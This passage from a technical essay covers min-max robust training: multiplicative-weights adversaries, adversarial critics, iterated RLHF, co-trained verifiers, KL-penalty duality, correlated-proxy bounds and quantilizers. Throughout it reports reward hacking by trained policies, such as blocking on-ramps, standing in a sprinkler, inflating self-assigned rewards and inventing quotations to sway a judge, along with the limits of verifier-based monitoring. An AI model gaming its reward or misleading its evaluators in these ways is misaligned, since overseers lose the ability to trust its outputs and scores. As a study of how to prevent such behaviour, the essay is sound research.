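The inequality holds because each $\theta_t$ is a best response to $q_t$, and the lowest loss against any fixed adversary is at most $V$, as the second section showed. The left-hand side is the worst-case risk of a mixture that draws one of the $T$ solutions at random. If the adversary's regret shrinks towards zero, the mixture's worst-case risk is at most slightly higher than that of the best single solution. The argument doesn't need convexity. If the outer player's loss exceeds the best-response loss by $\varepsilon$ on average, the bound rises by $\varepsilon$.

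Changing the adversary every round doesn't by itself shrink the regret, which stays at 0.5 in the second section's cycle between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. In that cycle, the model's loss against each new adversary is 0, but a mixture of the two models has a loss of 0.5 on both groups, twice the value $V = 0.25$.

### An adversary that remembers every round

Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, use an adversary that takes all earlier rounds into account. It mixes $m$ loss functions $L_1, \dots, L_m$ with values between 0 and 1, such as the losses on $m$ groups. In round $t$ it sets the weights

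$$w_t(i) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{s<t} L_i(\theta_s)\Big),$$

so each round multiplies the weight of $L_i$ by $e^{\eta L_i}$ before rescaling. This method is known as multiplicative weights. An ordinary training run then minimises the weighted loss and returns $\theta_t$. After $T$ rounds the algorithm outputs all $T$ models, each with probability $1/T$.

If this adversary starts from the 90/10 mix with $\eta = 1$, the two-group model moves from $x = 0.1$ to 0.20, 0.31, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.47 over the next five rounds, and then approaches 0.5. The weights change gradually, so the model doesn't jump between the extremes.

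Chen and colleagues don't require each training run to find the exact minimum. They assume that it ends with a weighted loss at most $\alpha$ times the lowest possible. With $\eta = \sqrt{\log m / 2T}$, their Theorem 1 guarantees

$$\max_{i} \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_i(\theta_t) \;\le\; \alpha V + \sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{T}}.$$

The last term bounds the adversary's regret. The table gives its size.

| Number of objectives $m$ | 50 rounds | 5,000 rounds |
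|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.053 |

Adding objectives raises the regret bound only slightly, but dividing the bound by ten takes a hundred times as many rounds, and each round is a complete training run. More rounds don't reduce $\alpha$, so if every run ends 20% above the lowest weighted loss, the guarantee can't get below $1.2V$.

### The guarantee belongs to the mixture

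The cake example shows why keeping only the last model can fail. The chooser starts with a coin toss, against which every cut is equally good, so suppose the cutter leaves the left piece empty. The right piece was the better choice, so the chooser favors it in the next round, and the cutter's best response is to leave the right piece empty. The two pieces' totals are now equal, so the chooser returns to the coin toss and the two rounds repeat. After an even number of rounds, the mixture of cuts has an expected loss of $V = 0.5$ whichever piece the chooser takes, but each individual cut, including the last, has a worst-case risk of 1.

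The mixture also protects only against an adversary that commits before the random draw. A chooser who sees which cut was drawn will take the whole cake every time. Similarly, if a company deploys one model drawn at random, the bound doesn't cover an attacker who can study that model.

In convex problems the bound also holds for the average of the solutions, and the average of the two cuts is an even split. Averaging the weights of neural networks has no such justification, but Chen and colleagues prove that averaging the networks' predictions works if the loss is convex in the prediction, as cross-entropy is. This requires keeping all $T$ networks as an ensemble. They also show that finding a single solution close to the min-max value can be NP-hard, even with an exact solver for every weighted problem.

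They tested the method on MNIST digits with four kinds of image corruption at a time. Over 50 rounds, it clearly beat a baseline that kept equal weights on the four corruptions. For one set of corruptions, the worst-case loss was 1.31 for a network drawn at random from the 50 and 0.34 for the ensemble. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover these results, because cross-entropy can exceed 1 and nobody knows $\alpha$ for a neural network.

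The outer player's error remains the weak point in newer work. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, uses the same scheme to find changes that would get a rejected loan applicant accepted by several competing models. The guarantee includes the outer player's average error as a separate term. For decision trees, the solver gives a proven lower bound on the best possible loss, so Jabbari can bound this error in every round. For neural networks, the solver finds only local solutions and gives no such bound, so Jabbari relies on experiments.

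### What is lost with neural networks

A complete training run per round takes a lot of compute, so most methods for neural networks alternate small gradient steps for the two players. The players may then cycle instead of settling. Suppose the loss is $\theta q$, and both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time. Each step moves them 0.5% further from the equilibrium at $\theta = q = 0$, and after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as at the start. Kenton and colleagues, however, saw no clear cycles when they matched policies and critics from neighbouring stages of their debate training against each other.

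The inner maximisation is also NP-hard in general when the loss isn't concave in $q$. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, therefore replace the perfect adversary with a toolkit of $k$ search algorithms, such as gradient ascent from several random starting points. For a given $\theta$, algorithm $\mathcal{A}_i$ returns the case $\mathcal{A}_i(\theta)$, and the adversary plays the most damaging one. The outer player minimises

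$$g(\theta) = \max_{i \le k} f(\theta, \mathcal{A}_i(\theta)),$$

averaged over the random starting points. Its gradient includes the effect of $\theta$ on each algorithm's answer, much as in unrolled GAN training. If the loss and the algorithms are smooth, the method makes almost steady progress and can't get stuck in a cycle. It reaches an approximately stationary point, to accuracy $\epsilon$, after a number of gradient computations proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$.

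This guarantee is weaker than $V + \mathrm{Reg}_T$ in two ways. First, at a stationary point no small change in $\theta$ reduces the loss much, but the loss may still be far above its minimum. Second, $g$ is only a lower bound on the worst-case risk, because the search for the worst case may miss the maximum.

### A critic that names a likely flaw

The adversary in Chen and colleagues' game can compute every model's loss on every objective because the data come with correct labels. Free-form text has no such labels, so *RLAC* (2025), short for "Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic", uses an external validator instead.

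A generator writes a short biography, for example. The critic, a second language model, reads it and names one fact that is probably wrong, and the validator checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0, and vice versa if it is right. For programs, the critic proposes a test case and the validator runs it. Both models then train on the results.

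An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion, so its score is the minimum over all criteria. The critic searches for the criterion the answer fails, which makes this a min-max game. If the critic searches well, training needs far fewer checks. With an 8-billion-parameter model writing eight-sentence biographies, *RLAC* raised factual precision, the share of stated facts that are correct, from 0.653 to 0.889 with about 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 0.867 with 439,000 checks. Early in *RLAC*'s training, before the critic had learned to find errors, precision dipped to 0.641.

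Two of the paper's experiments test which parts matter, one with a frozen critic and the other with random labels in place of the validator's verdicts. The table shows average results per biography for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Updated critic, random labels | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic, true labels | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
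| Updated critic, true labels | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

The frozen critic led to slightly higher precision than the updated one, but its generator stated fewer facts. *RLAC* calls this higher precision superficial, because a generator can avoid criticism by writing less. A reader who cares most about errors might still prefer the frozen version, whose generator made about one fewer error per biography. The test covered only 50 people, and even if we treat all their facts as independent, the 0.008 difference in precision is only about half its standard error.

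The critics differed more. By round 16, about 40% of the facts the updated critic named were wrong, compared with 19% for the frozen critic. With either critic, about 18% of all facts in the final test biographies were wrong. If the training biographies had a similar error rate, the frozen critic had become hardly better than picking a fact at random.

On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the updated critic's share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic had begun to produce minor variations of earlier tests. The generator's pass rate was 91.5% before training, 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the updated one. These scores match the paper's results on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems, so they correspond to 150, 151 and 153 solved problems. The two-problem difference between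 the critics could easily be chance. The drop in the frozen critic's detection rate is better evidence that the generator had adapted to it.

Random labels eliminated the entire gain in precision, but freezing the critic preserved it. A frozen critic does less harm here than a frozen judge because it only selects which fact to check, while the validator determines the reward. The generator can still benefit from errors that the critic never selects, but it can't get the validator to accept a false claim.

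### Retraining a reward model in rounds

Many tasks have no automatic validator, so developers collect new human comparisons and retrain the reward model between rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model compared the answers, and a new proxy reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from the comparisons.

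The gap between the proxy score and the true score narrowed from round to round. The first-round policy's true score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200, while fourth-round policies that restarted from the original model stayed above zero at the same divergence. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every version.

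Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. More data would help anyway, but proxies trained only on the latest round also did better than the first one, with no more data, so it matters that the comparisons cover the current policy's outputs. Keeping the old comparisons probably helps for the same reason that memory helps in the repeated game: the reward model still penalizes old exploits, so the policy can't return to them.

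Restarting the policy from the original model in every round also helped. Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor failed to recover, even though the reward model had improved. The repeated-game bound assumes a new best response in each round, which a policy stuck near an old exploit doesn't provide.

Retraining the critic every round may not be enough, even with correct labels. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) retrained a small reward network on true scores for the policy's outputs. They added five outputs each round and kept only the latest 50. Over 4,000 rounds, the policy first approached the best output and then drifted away from it, which they call alignment collapse. The policy determines the reward model's next training data, and retraining on outputs that exploit an error can reinforce that error.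 Collapse was particularly likely when the reward network was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger network often did much better.

Their remedy makes the policy account for its effect on the next reward model. They tested it on a 1-billion-parameter language model, and another model compared the answers to 817 questions. A version that computed this effect from the true preferences won 440 comparisons against ordinary retraining and lost 256. A version that estimated it from successive reward models won 242 and lost 201. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) also reports that earlier algorithms for updating a policy on fresh comparisons collapsed after some number of batches.

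### Training a verifier alongside the policy

On reasoning problems, developers can update a verifier during training instead of between rounds. Freezing it usually makes the results worse. In one *RL Tango* (2025) experiment, a policy with a frozen verifier made no progress for 20 steps and ended up less accurate than the baseline. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), freezing the verifier lowered scores on all five benchmarks, and the verifier made more errors as the policy changed.

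Joint training can fail in other ways. The verifier in *$V_1$* (2026) earns rewards for scores that agree with the correct answers, but it could collect a safe partial reward by scoring every solution 0.5. The paper prevents this by rewarding only scores near 0 or 1. The generator could also start writing empty solutions, which are easy to grade correctly. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses one model as both policy and verifier. Training it on correctly labelled examples didn't fully stop it from inflating its own rewards, so the method adds a penalty for approving answers that should fail.

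The source of the verifier's training signal matters as much as whether the verifier is updated. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), the verifier in *RL Tango* learns from the outcomes of whole solutions, so it keeps receiving information about correctness. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that such information can make updating unnecessary. Its verifier stays frozen and only gives feedback, while the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. The policy's first-attempt success rate, before any feedback, rose by about 30% relative to its starting value.

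### Why the loop needs fresh truth

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a verifier's own feedback can't replace such information. If some of the answers that a fixed verifier accepts are wrong, the verdicts, rewards and gradients are exactly the same as if every accepted answer were right. A monitor that uses only this record will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases.

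For the same reason, no method that uses only this record can guarantee a repair. If the right and wrong answers among those accepted were swapped, the method would make the same update, so an update that makes errors rarer in one case would make correct answers rarer in the other. This limit also applies to methods that retrain the critic using only its own scores on the policy's answers. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), for example, updates a reward model by self-supervision on the policy's current answers. This may improve the reward model on average, but it can't guarantee that errors the model already accepts will become rarer.

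To illustrate the problem, Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

They then audited accepted answers for true correctness and pushed the policy away from the errors they found. The push doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate grows, so correct answers increase as accepted errors decrease. With the verifier unchanged throughout, accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Their theorem requires the audits to cover every error the policy makes, so it doesn't guarantee the second result. Auditing a quarter may have been enough because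 the hint offered one easy error to copy.

Majority voting can partly replace true labels. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains a generator and a verifier together without an answer key, and reports that freezing the verifier hurts performance. A similar rival method collapsed from an accuracy of about 0.45 to nearly zero. *CoVerRL* avoided this by giving the verifier equal numbers of examples labelled right and wrong. But because the labels come from the vote, the loop can't detect a mistake that most of the model's answers share.

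The debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues is the strongest challenge to the view that updating the critic requires new information about which answers are correct, because their trained critic reduced exploitation of a frozen judge without any correct answers. In preliminary runs, frozen critics brought no improvement. The proof by Moya and colleagues doesn't cover this setup, because it assumes that the verdict on a given answer never changes, whereas the critic's objection can change the judge's verdict. Information about correctness enters when the judge checks the objection and finds that it holds. Updating the critic therefore helps only as long as the judge can tell a valid objection from an invalid one. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic learned to invent quotations from the answer it was criticising, and the judge was easily swayed.

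## When a fixed proxy does carry a guarantee

Developers usually combine a frozen reward model with a KL penalty, which earlier sections treated as a way to limit over-optimisation. With the right penalty, this combination can equal a max-min objective in which the adversary's problem has already been solved in closed form. (A reward is a negative loss, so here the policy maximises and the adversary minimises.) The penalised reward is then the exact worst case over some set of rewards, and the inner gap over that set is zero for every policy. This guarantee applies to the true reward only if the set contains it.

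### The adversary inside a KL penalty

Take a single prompt, and let the adversary subtract an amount $\Delta(y)$ from the frozen score $r(y)$ of each answer. A negative $\Delta(y)$ raises the score. The adversary may choose any $\Delta$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\big] \le 1.$$

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that for every policy $\pi$,

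$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \min_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \Delta],$$

where the minimum runs over all the allowed $\Delta$. The proof for this case is short. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{\Delta}{\beta} - \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}\Big] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big] \;\le\; 0.$$

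The adversary can therefore lower the average reward by at most $\beta$ times the KL divergence. It reaches this limit with $\Delta = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which lowers the scores of answers that the policy has made more common and raises the scores of the others.

Suppose there are two answers with scores 2 and 1, the reference policy picks each answer half the time, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy under the penalty picks the first answer 73% of the time. The adversary's best reply lowers the first score by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, so both become 1.62, which is the policy's guaranteed reward.

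If we froze this reply, every policy would get 1.62, including one that always picks the first answer and has a true worst case of 1.31. The coin-tossing chooser in the cake example caused the same problem. The KL penalty avoids this problem because it contains $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which changes with the policy, so the adversary still replies to every policy even though training keeps the reward $r$ fixed.

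### Entropy alone protects against the wrong errors

The earlier paper *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) finds a similar adversary in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds the policy's entropy, the average of $-\log\pi(y)$, to the reward. It proves that this objective equals the worst case over all rewards of the form $r(y) - \log q(y)$, where $q$ is any probability distribution. But $-\log q(y)$ is never negative, so every reward in this set is at least as high as the original. In the two-answer example, the "worst case" is 2.31 for both answers, although neither has a score above 2.

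Such a guarantee doesn't help against a critic that overrates outputs. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) states that the method isn't robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Brekelmans and colleagues show that measuring divergence from a reference policy fixes this, because the adversary can then lower some scores as well. This change also removes the odd conclusion in the 2021 paper's appendix that a stronger entropy term might make a policy less robust.

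The 2021 paper also proves a form of robustness to changes in the environment, if training uses a more pessimistic reward. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put a barrier in the way. The ordinary policy always took the same route and almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got around it. Eysenbach and Levine found this robustness only when the entropy term had a relatively large weight.

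In principle, a frozen reward can reproduce the robust solution for any set of rewards. If the robust policy $\pi^*$ for the set gives every answer some probability, then maximising the frozen reward $\log\pi^*(y)$ plus the policy's entropy returns $\pi^*$. Eysenbach and Levine prove a result of this kind, but finding the right reward still requires solving the robust optimisation problem. The fixed group weights in the second section have the same drawback.

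### Why the true reward may lie outside the set

The true reward $r^*$ corresponds to $\Delta = r - r^*$, the critic's error. The KL guarantee covers the true reward only if the average of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ under the reference policy is at most 1. If the critic overrates some answers, it must therefore underrate others enough to compensate for the guarantee to apply.

The earlier example with junk outputs fails this test at every $\beta$, because its critic overrates the junk and underrates nothing. We can repair the guarantee by subtracting a correction:

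$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{e/\beta}\big].$$

This follows from the same proof without its last step. The table applies it to the best policy for each $\beta$. The reference policy's true quality is 0.495.

| $\beta$ | Penalised reward | Correction | Guaranteed quality | True quality |
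|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The corrected guarantee holds in every row, and at $\beta = 0.7$ it is tight. But computing the correction requires knowing the critic's errors, and the exponential gives enormous weight to rare, large errors. If one output in 10,000 were junk, the correction at $\beta = 0.1$ would still be 0.28. A random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain no junk 90% of the time, and we would estimate the correction as zero.

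### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Another way to define the set is to assume that the proxy is positively correlated with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call such a reward a correlated proxy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy that optimises a correlated proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy.

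One of the paper's examples is a simulation in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive much as people do, higher average speed tends to go with shorter commuting time. But the policy that maximises average speed uses its cars to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

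A high correlation doesn't rule out reward hacking. If half the ordinary outputs in the junk example have a quality of 0.3 and half 0.7, and the critic scores them correctly, the correlation between score and quality is 0.84. But the junk still gets the highest score, even though its true quality is 0.

To state the guarantee, let $\kappa$ be the correlation and let $z$ be the proxy score, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Write $\bar z$ for the average of $z$ under the trained policy, and $\chi^2$ for the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

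$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*]}{\sigma^*} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\bar z - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where $\sigma^*$ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy. If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has improved on the reference policy in true reward. This suggests maximising the proxy minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a smaller multiple when the correlation is higher.

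The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL to outputs that the reference policy rarely gives. For the earlier policy that gave a one-in-a-million output 1% of the time, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, but the chi-squared is about 100.

In tasks with many steps, the guarantee also depends on what the penalty compares. The usual penalty compares the two policies' choices in each situation, whereas the theorem compares how often they reach each situation and what they do there. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy's choices but let blood glucose go far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on choices alone can give a guarantee in general. For a language model that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are the same.

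The experiments tested the penalties on five tasks. In the tomato task, a robot waters plants but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. In the language task, a large reward model supplied the "true" reward and a small one served as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using each method's best penalty strength.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on choices | Chi-squared | Trained on true reward |
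|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five tasks. The chi-squared penalty on visited situations did best in the glucose and tomato tasks. For the language model, its advantage over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The researchers didn't train the language model on the "true" reward because enough optimisation could exploit that reward as well. They also chose each penalty strength by the true reward of the resulting policy, which nobody could do in a real application.

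### Solving for the worst correlated reward

The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues holds, but it isn't the exact worst case. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) solves the adversary's problem exactly. The adversary can choose any reward that, under the reference policy, has correlation $\kappa$ with the proxy and a given mean and standard deviation. The paper uses Lagrange multipliers, but splitting the quantities into correlated and uncorrelated parts gives the same result more quickly.

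Scale the true reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. We can then write

$$r^* = \kappa z + \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\;u, \qquad \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = 1 + \bar z\, z + w,$$

where $u$ and $w$ both have mean 0 and no correlation with $z$. The variance of $u$ is 1 and that of $w$ is $\chi^2 - \bar z^2$. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging over the reference policy gives

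$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] = \kappa\bar z + \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,u] \;\ge\; \kappa\bar z - \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \bar z^2}.$$

The adversary reaches this minimum by making $u$ a negative multiple of $w$, which lowers the reward of outputs that the policy has made more common than their proxy scores explain.

Liu and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that the right-hand side is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The theorem requires that the true reward belong to the set and that the policy never do anything the reference policy never does.

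Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the policy has raised the average proxy score by one standard deviation, so $\bar z = 1$. The guaranteed improvement depends on how far the policy moved.

| $\chi^2$ | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.46 | −1.0 |

At a divergence of 1.2, the policy is certain to have improved by at least 0.11 standard deviations. At a divergence of 4, it could be one standard deviation worse than the reference policy, so improvement isn't guaranteed. The exact solution gives a tighter bound than the theorem, but both bounds are positive in the same cases, when $\bar z$ is positive and $\bar z^2 > (1-\kappa^2)\chi^2$. The divergence can't be less than $\bar z^2$, so in this example, where the correlation is 0.5, improvement is guaranteed only for divergences from 1 to 1.33.

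The correlation of 0.84 in the junk example leaves more room for a guaranteed improvement. If a policy raises the share of the better ordinary outputs from 49.5% to 60%, at the expense of the worse ones, the guaranteed improvement is 0.13 and the true improvement is 0.20. For the policy that produces only junk, the bound and the true change are both −2.4.

### How the exact solution performed

Liu and colleagues trained policies on the max-min objective in the same five tasks and compared them with policies trained using ORPO, the fixed-proxy method of Laidlaw and colleagues. The table shows each policy's true reward and its worst-case reward over the set, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0.

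| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min policies had a better worst case in all five tasks, usually by a wide margin, but a lower true reward in three of them. In the pandemic task, ORPO earned a lower true reward than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

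However, all five max-min worst cases are negative, so Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee that any of these policies improved on the reference policy, even though all five did. Copying the reference policy scores exactly 0, so a complete solution could never score below 0. Training evidently didn't solve the policy's maximization problem, although the formula solved the adversary's minimization problem.

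Liu and colleagues got a positive guarantee in a second version that restricted the set of rewards to weighted sums of the proxy's features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic task. The worst case was then +0.20 for traffic and +0.65 for the pandemic. But the true rewards also depended on commuting time and the political cost of restrictions, which the proxies lacked. When they recalculated the worst case using the true rewards' features, it fell to −0.12 for traffic and −0.17 for the pandemic.

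Both methods also require estimating how often the policy reaches each situation compared with the reference policy. This can't be calculated directly in a complex task, so they train a discriminator to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The penalty depends on this discriminator, which must be updated as the policy changes even though the proxy stays fixed.

An undertrained discriminator can underestimate how far the policy has moved, which makes the computed worst case too optimistic. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's original discriminator was undertrained. Training it longer improved the worst case from −19,600 to −13,500 in traffic and from −1.5 to −1.1 in the tomato task, where ORPO then beat the max-min policy. They also prove a bound on the discriminator's error that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving this part of the error takes sixteen times as much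 data.

### Limiting how much more common an output can become

A cap on the density ratio gives a guarantee that requires no correlation at all. Laidlaw and colleagues mention quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016, as an alternative way to avoid reward hacking. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy score, keeps the top fraction $s$, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its original probability. No output becomes more than $1/s$ times as common as before. For any harm $h(y)$ that is never negative,

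$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h] \;\le\; \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[h].$$

If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million outputs, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% causes one at most once in 100,000. This holds even if the proxy scores the disasters highest. The quantilizer limits how far the policy can reweight its own outputs, using the same kind of cap that limited the adversary's reweighting of the data in the third section.

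In the junk example with varied ordinary outputs, the average quality of all outputs is 0.495. Keeping the top half raises the average to 0.69, while keeping only the top 10% raises it to 0.63. In the top 2%, half the outputs are junk and the average falls to 0.35. The top 1% are all junk.

The cap limits harm but doesn't guarantee improvement. To get a condition that does, we can combine the cap with the correlation bound, since a quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is $1/s - 1$. If the proxy scores follow a bell curve, keeping the top half guarantees an improvement only if the correlation is above 0.60. For the top 10% the threshold is 0.81, and for the top 1% it is 0.96. Selection may well help at lower correlations, for instance if the proxy's errors are random noise, but the guarantee must also hold when the errors concentrate among the highest scores.

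The cap must also apply to the whole sequence of choices. If a policy makes ten choices in a row and each may become ten times as common, a particular sequence may become ten billion times as common.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

Each guarantee depends on a quantity that can't be calculated from the proxy alone. The KL guarantee requires a bound on the critic's errors at the chosen $\beta$, the correlation guarantee requires $\kappa$, and a quantilizer requires the reference policy's rate of harm. The worst case can change greatly with the assumed value. The traffic policy that Liu and colleagues trained for a correlation of 0.3 has a worst case of −268 at that value, −2,795 at 0.1 and −22 at 0.9. They tried several correlations for each task and kept the one with the best worst case, which doesn't show that the true reward has that correlation.

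When some true rewards are available, they suggest estimating the correlation and using the lower end of a confidence interval. If 100 graded outputs give an estimate of 0.5, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.63. At 0.34, the guaranteed improvement of 0.11 in the worked example becomes a possible loss of 0.08. With the same estimate, it would take about 290 graded outputs to keep the guarantee positive.

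The graded outputs also have to come from the policy that the penalty uses as its reference. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) study methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons from another source. They construct a case with three options in which a bad option appears so rarely in the data that a single chance preference for it can mislead training. If its true reward is one point below that of a good option, people still prefer it 27% of the time. For a dataset of any size, the chance that the trained policy falls short of the best one by over 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least about 10%. This applies to several common methods, including some that penalise divergence from the initial model, and to a chi-squared method if its penalty is weak enough. The known chi-squared guarantees for preference learning are consistent with this result because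 they assume that the comparisons come from the initial model.

Even perfect knowledge of the reference policy's behaviour gives no information about outputs it never produces. Liu and colleagues note that their adversary can make the reward for such outputs arbitrarily low, which is why Theorem 1 excludes them. A language model usually gives every possible text some tiny probability, so the theorem's condition holds in theory, but any realistic sample will omit most of those texts.

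Rare outputs cause the same problem. In the junk example, a sample of 100 outputs contains no junk 37% of the time. When that happens, every score in the sample matches the true quality, so the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the penalty disappears. The policy that maximises the supposed guarantee then outputs only junk.
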